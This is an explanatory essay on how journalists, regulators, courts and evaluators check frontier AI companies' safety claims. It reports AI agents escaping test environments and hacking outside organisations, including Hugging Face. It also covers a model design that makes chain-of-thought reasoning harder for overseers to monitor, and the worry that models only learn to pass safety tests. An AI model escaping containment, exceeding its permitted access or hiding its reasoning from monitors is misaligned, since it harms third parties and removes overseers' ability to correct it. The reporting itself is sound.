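# Investigative Journalism as a Check on AI Companies, and the State of Reporting on AI Safety

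## What is there to check at an AI company, and who does the checking?

Investigative reporting on artificial intelligence establishes facts about AI systems and the organisations behind them that someone has kept hidden or nobody had assembled. Much of it now concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. These companies test their own models for danger and publish their own accounts of the results. A safety claim is a company's public statement about how dangerous its model is, how its staff tested the model or how the company controls the risks. Reporters are one of several groups that try to find out whether such claims are true, and they have the least formal power.

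Even whether a model counts as "frontier" depends partly on private information. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains such models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Companies usually keep their training figures secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. So for most of 2026, people outside the company could not have determined which Claude models the statute covered.

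### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California requires large developers to have one and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can easily check the wording by comparing the old text with the new. In March 2026, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman pointed out in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilaterally hold back a new model if it did not yet know how to make that model safe. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether staff follow the policy when a launch is a week away.

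A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, safety tests and known faults. California accepts a system card as the transparency report that it requires at launch. Large developers must include in that report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can test some of the card's claims about how it behaves. But Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the safeguards in a company's own app may be missing when other firms build on the same model, so two testers can see quite different behaviour.

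The evaluation results in these documents come from structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and they are harder to check. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies hold: logs of user conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data that shaped the model's behaviour, and internal test scores. They conclude that independent verification of safety claims is "nearly impossible", though their data is a count of research papers, not a record of failed attempts at verification. The conclusion seems too strong for claims about how a released model behaves, but it looks about right for claims that rest on internal evidence. For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has a section on whether AI was speeding up AI research. The section drew on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the model, according to METR's *Updated Review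 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but the public got only summaries of this evidence.

More access would not settle everything either. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. They do report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

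Voluntary promises are another thing to check. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asked how outsiders could verify this, since they had not seen the original date and would not see training begin. The post did find a partial check in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the disclosure is decent evidence that the schedule changed, but outsiders still depend on the company for the dates.

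Anthropic does not really dispute the general picture. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and offers figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. These disclosures are useful, but the company chose which figures to release.

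### Boards and regulators

A company's directors have the broadest formal access to its internal information. They can ask management for documents and can dismiss the chief executive. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to show the disclosures to officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director whom a disclosure accuses. But directors owe their duties to the company and have no general duty to tell the public what they learn. Their power also depends on other people's cooperation. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within a week he was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

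Among regulators, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest tools. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, appoint experts to evaluate a model (with access to source code if needed), and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Joel Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and did not name the developers it had asked about safety.

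It is unclear how far the European Commission will push to enforce the EU's AI Act. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. Christoph describes the responsible unit as small and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. The Act also may not cover incidents during testing, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. In *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Punto Informatico quoted a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Nobody has yet tried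 that reading in court.

California's law allows less scrutiny of the companies. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition of an incident is narrow. A model that hacked another company, hurt nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage would seem to count only if it had also deceived its own developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false statements about such risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic would take in that much in about half an hour at the $19 billion annualised revenue that Goldman's newsletter gave for it in March 2026. The law's computing threshold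 leaves another gap. McCandlish said Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it tenfold.

The federal government had no equivalent law at the end of November 2026. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its sponsors were still rewriting the clause on how far it would override state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Congress can issue subpoenas without a new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won both chambers in November have promised to investigate AI companies. They do not take control until January.

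### Invited testers, courts and employees

Outside testers see more than any reporter does, on terms that the company helps to write. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the fullest so far. Reuters reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other testers have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

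Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it works this way because some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators see that information and report reasoned conclusions to everyone else. The first big test of this arrangement had a mixed result. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers were told what was missing but could not retrace the reasoning.

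Testers invited by a company can still criticize it. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. The more serious limit is that the company chooses who tests it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*), but experts told Reuters that they worry about independence while Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers.

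Courts can force companies to disclose information that testers have to negotiate for. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a company may have to produce internal emails that it would never show a visitor, and some of them become public. But a court acts only when someone brings a claim, the documents have to be relevant to that claim, and a judge can keep them sealed. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against developers by the spring of 2025, and they also describe suits over harm to teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots. These suits concern injuries that people say have already happened, and it is much harder to sue over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

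Employees cannot compel a company to disclose information, but they often don't need to, because they ran the test or sat in the meeting. Their contracts and the fear of losing their jobs stop them from speaking out. California's protection for safety staff covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but does not mention the press.

### What a reporter lacks, and what a reporter has

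A reporter cannot subpoena documents or demand an interview. Public records laws give access to the files of government agencies, not private companies. AI companies must report some information to the state of California, but the state has exempted incident reports, internal-risk summaries and safety employees' reports from its Public Records Act. The public is due to get anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, starting in 2027. Reporters also have no right to test a model before release, so unless the company offers a preview, they get access on the same day as customers.

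But reporters can talk to people the company has not put forward, promise not to name them, and publish without the company's approval. They also choose their own questions, which may matter most. METR was inside Anthropic to assess certain risks, whereas Reuters could look into the review arrangements themselves. In the same week that Anthropic announced METR's new access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

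That story is a small piece of investigative reporting, because it revealed a fact about private negotiations that affects how far the public can trust the reviews. Most coverage of AI companies is not investigative. Daily news reporting tells readers what has just happened or is about to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from December 2026, is a typical example. Unnamed people said that the Commission planned formal proceedings within weeks, and a spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. Investigations also use anonymous sources, but Bloomberg used them here to learn early of a decision that the Commission would presumably have announced anyway.

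Access journalism depends on interviews, early information or visits that the subject can grant or withdraw. *Turning compute into intelligence*, from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, is an interview with an Anthropic researcher about how the company decides which experiments get computing power. An outsider would struggle to learn that any other way. The interviewer also put it to the researcher that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, but that figure came from Anthropic's own essay.

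Commentary is argument about facts that are already public, and the Tech Trenches post on the training delay is an example. Commentary can overlap with investigation, though. The post compared an investor prospectus with a chief executive's essay, which is a little of what investigators do, without using an inside source.

### From risk scores to general models

Reporters were investigating algorithms before the current AI companies mattered much, starting with systems that public bodies used. The best-known case is the study of COMPAS by ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica published its findings in 2016 as *Machine Bias* and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

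ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Through a public records request to the sheriff, it obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored there in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked who faced a new charge within two years, a period they took from Northpointe's user guide. They also checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that about 4 percent were wrong. The score predicted reoffending correctly 61 percent of the time, but its mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white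 defendants as low risk.

Northpointe defended the scores as unbiased by pointing to different measures, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts. On one of these measures, the scores looked similarly reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of numbers can be right, because if one group reoffends more often, a score that is equally reliable for both groups will tend to flag more of that group, including more people who never reoffend. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both ideas of fairness at once. ProPublica had measured a real disparity, but whether the scores were biased depends on which errors one thinks matter.

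Almost everything that made that study possible is missing at a frontier AI company. The COMPAS scores were held by a sheriff, whose records were covered by an open-records law, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hold their own logs and test results. COMPAS gave each person a score that reporters could compare with what that person did over the next two years. A general model produces text, code and actions that vary with every prompt, and the most serious safety claims are about catastrophes that have not happened, so reporters have no outcomes to count. They can still test a released model, but much of their work has moved from measuring a system to examining the company behind it: what its staff knew before a launch, which tests they ran or skipped, and whether managers followed their published policy.

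## How do reporters find out what AI companies keep private?

Reporters learn what happened inside AI companies mostly from leaked documents, interviews, evidence in lawsuits, and public records that few others have compared. These sources have different weaknesses. A leaked contract can establish its terms but rarely who had read them, and several former employees can agree about an event that only one of them saw.

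### Leaked documents: OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the same week. Almost nobody who had left the company would talk about why. On May 17, Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

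At that point readers mostly had to take Piper's word for what the agreement said. The only named witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He had publicly confirmed that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI did not respond before publication, but a spokesperson later told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources said they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper raised this with the spokesperson, they replied only, "This statement reflects reality."

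On May 18 Sam Altman conceded on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, and that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Four days later Vox published Piper's follow-up, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. By then the open questions were who had known about the provision and whether the company had ever enforced it.

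The incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity bear on what Altman knew. They said that a departing employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. Other clauses let the company cut a dismissed employee's holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could take part in share sales. Altman signed the papers on April 10, 2023, 13 months before he said he had not known about the 60-day clause, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. This does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

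Vox wrote that the signatures "complicate" the executives' claims. Gizmodo, summarising the same documents, wrote that they "suggest Altman did know". The signatures seem to support Vox's wording better than Gizmodo's.

The evidence is arguably worse for Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. But he had signed a separation letter that plainly said a departing employee must sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. That condition is harder to miss in such a letter than among the many clauses of incorporation papers. Vox also had emails in which OpenAI representatives pressed people to sign. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, and when one person asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity"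 and added that this was true for everyone. So at least some staff knew about the threat and were using it. The emails do not show which executives had approved this.

None of the documents contradicted the claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, but they showed why that claim might not reassure former employees. After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his shares but told him that he could not join future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares, so he would keep his equity but might be unable to sell it for years. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked. Vox did not establish who had authorised the threat, and it reported no case in which OpenAI had shut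 someone out of a sale.

Readers also cannot judge from documents alone whether the terms are normal, so Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Vox then posted the key documents, including three versions of the exit papers, so anyone could check the quotations.

On May 22 OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and contacting former employees to release them from the ones they had signed, unless the clause bound both sides. It apologised for not changing the language sooner. Piper thought the company should also promise that nobody would lose the right to sell shares for refusing to sign or for criticising it, but it did not.

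### Insiders who talk

Reporters often can't get documents and have to build a story from interviews. In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of security at OpenAI, which AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*. It appeared three weeks after the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The story cites five people familiar with the matter, but not all five support every point. The text in The Indian Express shows how the sourcing differs from point to point.

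| Point in the story | People cited | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and some raised them before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 | Five | It invests heavily in security and is among the most targeted organisations in the world |
| Anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work | Five | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories |
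| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack | Five | It has since restricted access to sensitive work (one of the five agreed) |
| OpenAI did not regularly review the security of internal tools, including the "sandboxes" where researchers stress-test models | Three | It now conducts regular reviews |
| The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a 2023 memo warning that China could infiltrate the company | Three | None on the memo itself |
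| A senior product executive recently took charge of securing internal systems | Two | None |
| That executive moved a quarter of production engineers to security work in August | One | None |

The right-hand column is as useful as the middle one. When OpenAI says that it "now" reviews its tools, it does not dispute that it once failed to. It does dispute how much of value was exposed in its code. OpenAI said that its main repository did not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and probably the most valuable thing a thief could take. The story is good evidence that access inside the company was very wide, but it is unclear how much damage a spy could have done with that access.

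Five sources also may not be independent of one another. Reporters interview people separately and avoid telling one what another has said, so that sources don't copy one another during the reporting. This does not help if all five heard the same account from the same colleague years ago, or if they share a grievance. Reuters told readers how many people backed each point, but "familiar with the matter" could describe someone who attended the meetings with the board or someone who heard about them afterwards. One of the central claims, that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, is a conclusion some employees drew, and more sources could confirm only that employees believed it.

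The best support for the five comes from outside the company. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers. That fits the warning that outsiders could get in fairly easily, but it does not show that they could have done so in 2022, when attackers had no such model. The arrest that prompted the story is weaker evidence for the older warnings, because a microphone in a meeting room has little to do with who could read the code.

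Interviews are more persuasive alongside messages from the time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported in The New York Times that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. The employees worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The Times had viewed the messages, so the evidence of the warning does not depend on anyone's memory, and nobody can have invented the warning after the escape. However, the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the employees. OpenAI said that it took such concerns seriously, according to a longer version of the Times story. Neither the emails nor the interviews establish that better monitoring would have prevented the escape, though it is a reasonable suspicion.

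Insiders can sometimes show whether a company kept a public promise. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team led by Sutskever and Leike, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it. Outsiders could not have learned this from published material. Such a claim is useful because it is specific enough for the company to refute with its own records.

Many insiders offer less detail. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risks and the confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The agreements may well explain the lack of detail. Still, a reporter cannot do much with a general accusation of recklessness, but can check a claim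 about a missing share of computing power.

### Court discovery

Lawsuits produce material that no source would dare to leak. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who put $38 million into it, sued the company in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In January 2026, Musk's lawyers revealed that they had obtained Brockman's private journal, hundreds of pages long, through discovery. Nobody had known the journal existed, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Heath (2026) reported *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* by reading thousands of pages of unsealed evidence.

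Litigants select what they file, though, so a court record is not neutral. Musk's lawyers wrote that on a 2017 call Musk had insisted OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes from that call. In them, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or C-corp, both of which are for-profit companies. The longer passage changes the meaning considerably, so anyone who reported only the filing would have misled readers.

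OpenAI also quoted selectively from Brockman's journal. The line that harmed OpenAI most is from November 2017, when Brockman wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says Brockman was explaining why they should not accept Musk's demand for a commitment, and that they never accepted it. The surrounding text is compatible with that explanation, but it includes Brockman's remark that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's version omits some text too, which it marks with an ellipsis. Both sides had now published overlapping extracts, but outsiders could not read the full journal.

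The trial made a great deal of evidence public, but neither the judge nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had deceived Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in January that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", as The Next Web reported, but she was deciding only whether the case should go to trial. In May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

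Testimony under oath can still settle smaller questions, such as who wrote a document. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported. That doesn't establish whether the accusation was true. Safety was a minor topic in the suit, which was about money and OpenAI's mission. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a safety step, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

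Courts also apply different rules of evidence from newsrooms. In March 2026, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal. The article was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, and nobody who had written it was going to testify. The judge allowed questions about an Economist article by two former board members because they could answer for what they had written. She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about his reasons for leaving. A newspaper can properly print all three. The Journal article and the posts were excluded because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the people who wrote them, so the exclusions are not evidence of whether the writers were wrong.

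A sworn statement in a court file can be weaker evidence than it looks. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's case. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported on the three-page declaration that one of them, Todor Markov, attached to it. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov was reasoning from events that other people had also seen, so his declaration is not an independent source for the point that Vox had left unproved. According to Futurism, Altman denied knowledge of the clause at a staff meeting, and Vox then published the papers with his signature. The Decoder quotes Markov as saying that "this course of events" led him to his view. The declaration is evidence that Altman made the denial to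 his own staff, but it adds only Markov's opinion to the Vox documents on whether the denial was false.

Markov had competing interests. By then he worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and would lose value if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to what he said about Altman. The judge later refused to accept the brief, on the grounds that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her.

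Evidence disclosed in one lawsuit can help plaintiffs in another obtain more. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023, and other newspapers and authors have joined the litigation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes how these plaintiffs learned of Brockman's journal from documents unsealed in Musk's case. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of the journal, along with 88 million logs of its models' output (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In May the same judge also ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from the Musk case.

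In their lawsuit, OpenAI and the publishers give each other much more material than the public sees. OpenAI can keep its lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets secret, because a judge in February overturned an order to disclose them (Law360). When the two sides filed their main arguments in September 2026, traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal remarks were redacted, according to PPC Land. In those filings, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions of articles in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both numbers could be correct, since OpenAI counted articles reproduced in its models' output and the publishers counted articles that went into the models.

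Later that month the court unsealed more of the publishers' filing. Walker (2026) quoted from it in *OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions” After Feeding Model Journalists’ Work*, an article for the news site Truthout, and wrote that Microsoft had "recognized" that millions of people would soon see the use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". The internal remark was one person's prediction about public opinion, not an admission of theft or the company's position. The publishers had picked it out of a vast body of documents because it helped them. One of those publishers is The Times, whose reporters cover OpenAI's security failures.

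### Official filings and old versions

Some of what reporters need is already public. In the United States, a tax-exempt organisation files an annual return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It covers income, assets, grants, senior officers' pay and links to related organisations. Reporters can use these returns to study OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by one. But the returns come out many months late and do not include the accounts of the for-profit business, where most of the work happens. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent that would have to file a Form 990.

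Company registries hold less information. Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies register, requires companies to file a short certificate and any amendments to it. During the Musk trial, the court heard that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate in 2022 to remove its open-source purpose, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Any reporter could have found that change in the registry four years earlier. The filing records the wording and date of the change, but the reason came from testimony, in which Altman said that open-sourcing would speed up competitors. Delaware does not require companies to file their internal operating agreements, so terms like the 60-day clause came out only through a leak.

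The easiest method is to compare a company's current policy with an older copy, which web archives often keep. Such a comparison is enough to show that Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model it could not make safe. In January 2024, reporters used the same method to find that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military use from its usage policy. These comparisons are very hard to dispute because the company wrote both texts, but they cannot show why the wording changed. The company may have stopped following a rule long before removing it.

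Reporters can also learn from comparing private documents. Piper found that OpenAI had threatened to cancel a man's equity in one set of exit papers and to block its sale in the next. Comparing the two showed that the company changed tactics when someone challenged it, which neither would have shown alone.

### Assembling the record

Reporters and others can also find things out by compiling scattered public facts. *The OpenAI Files*, published in June 2025, is the largest such compilation about one AI company. Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, used legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts to document OpenAI's governance, leaders and safety culture, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Seeing several years of departures and broken promises together, each easy to explain away on its own, helps readers judge whether there is a pattern.

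However, advocacy groups made that selection. Their report calls for reforms at OpenAI, and they had no particular reason to look for episodes in which the company kept its word. The number of entries is therefore poor evidence of how the company usually behaves. The individual documents are no less genuine, and a newsroom can use the collection as an index to them.

Compilations also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. The Vox documents led to Markov's declaration, which led to news stories about Altman's honesty. A dossier could list these as a leak, a court filing and press coverage that seem to confirm one another. But as evidence of what Altman knew, all three rely on his signatures on the incorporation papers.

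## What do sources risk by talking, and what protects them?

The people who gave documents and interviews to Vox and Reuters could have lost their jobs, their shares or both. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an inquiry into a leak. An unusual amount of detail about that inquiry has become public, but not the leaker's identity.

### The Astra report

The leak concerned OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on September 1, 2026, reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it show less of its "thinking". Since late 2024, OpenAI's models have written out their reasoning on hard problems before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and reading it is one of the main ways to catch a model planning something it should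 not.

A language model normally passes information forward through a stack of layers and produces a word, or part of one, at the end. The new technique, which engineers call recurrent depth, also sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model does more computing before it writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model that runs through 100 layers twice and reasons nearly as well as one with 200 layers, but uses less memory. The drawback is that more of the reasoning happens where nobody can read it.

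OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the next day in a post quoted by TNW (2026): "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He did not say what was confused or deny that OpenAI had used the technique, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed readable. Pachocki also said that Astra's computation before each word was at most about twice as deep as that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

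Later evidence mostly supports The Information. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It is less clear how much of the decrease comes from recurrent depth, since more capable models may need to write less down. So Pachocki may have had a fair complaint about the size of the effect, but The Information was right that Astra would be harder to monitor.

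### The leak inquiry

Three OpenAI safety researchers had been arguing against designs of this kind. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a 2025 paper on why companies should keep chains of thought readable, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reconstructs what they did in 2026. Over the summer, an outside researcher, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel of about two dozen people, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent the Redwood scientist a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised the two of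 them to talk about it.

Korbak had a separate reason to talk to the same Redwood scientist. OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR had hired the scientist to help read the logs. The two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Within weeks of The Information's story, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security officers called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named the Redwood scientist as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set these chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings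 and fired them. The Journal first learned of the firings from unnamed people.

### What each side says

OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their opinions played no part in their dismissal. On October 1, the company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, as Riley reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026). In a longer statement on October 9, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said OpenAI is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. They did not say what information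 the three had mishandled, explaining that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, IT did not act on her request to remove it, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake. Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing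 the ability to monitor its models, and Balesni gives a similar explanation.

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to an outside researcher on an app that OpenAI had not approved. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, which implies that it was one of them. The two sides disagree about whether Korbak and Balesni shared any secrets and whether OpenAI had approved the contacts.

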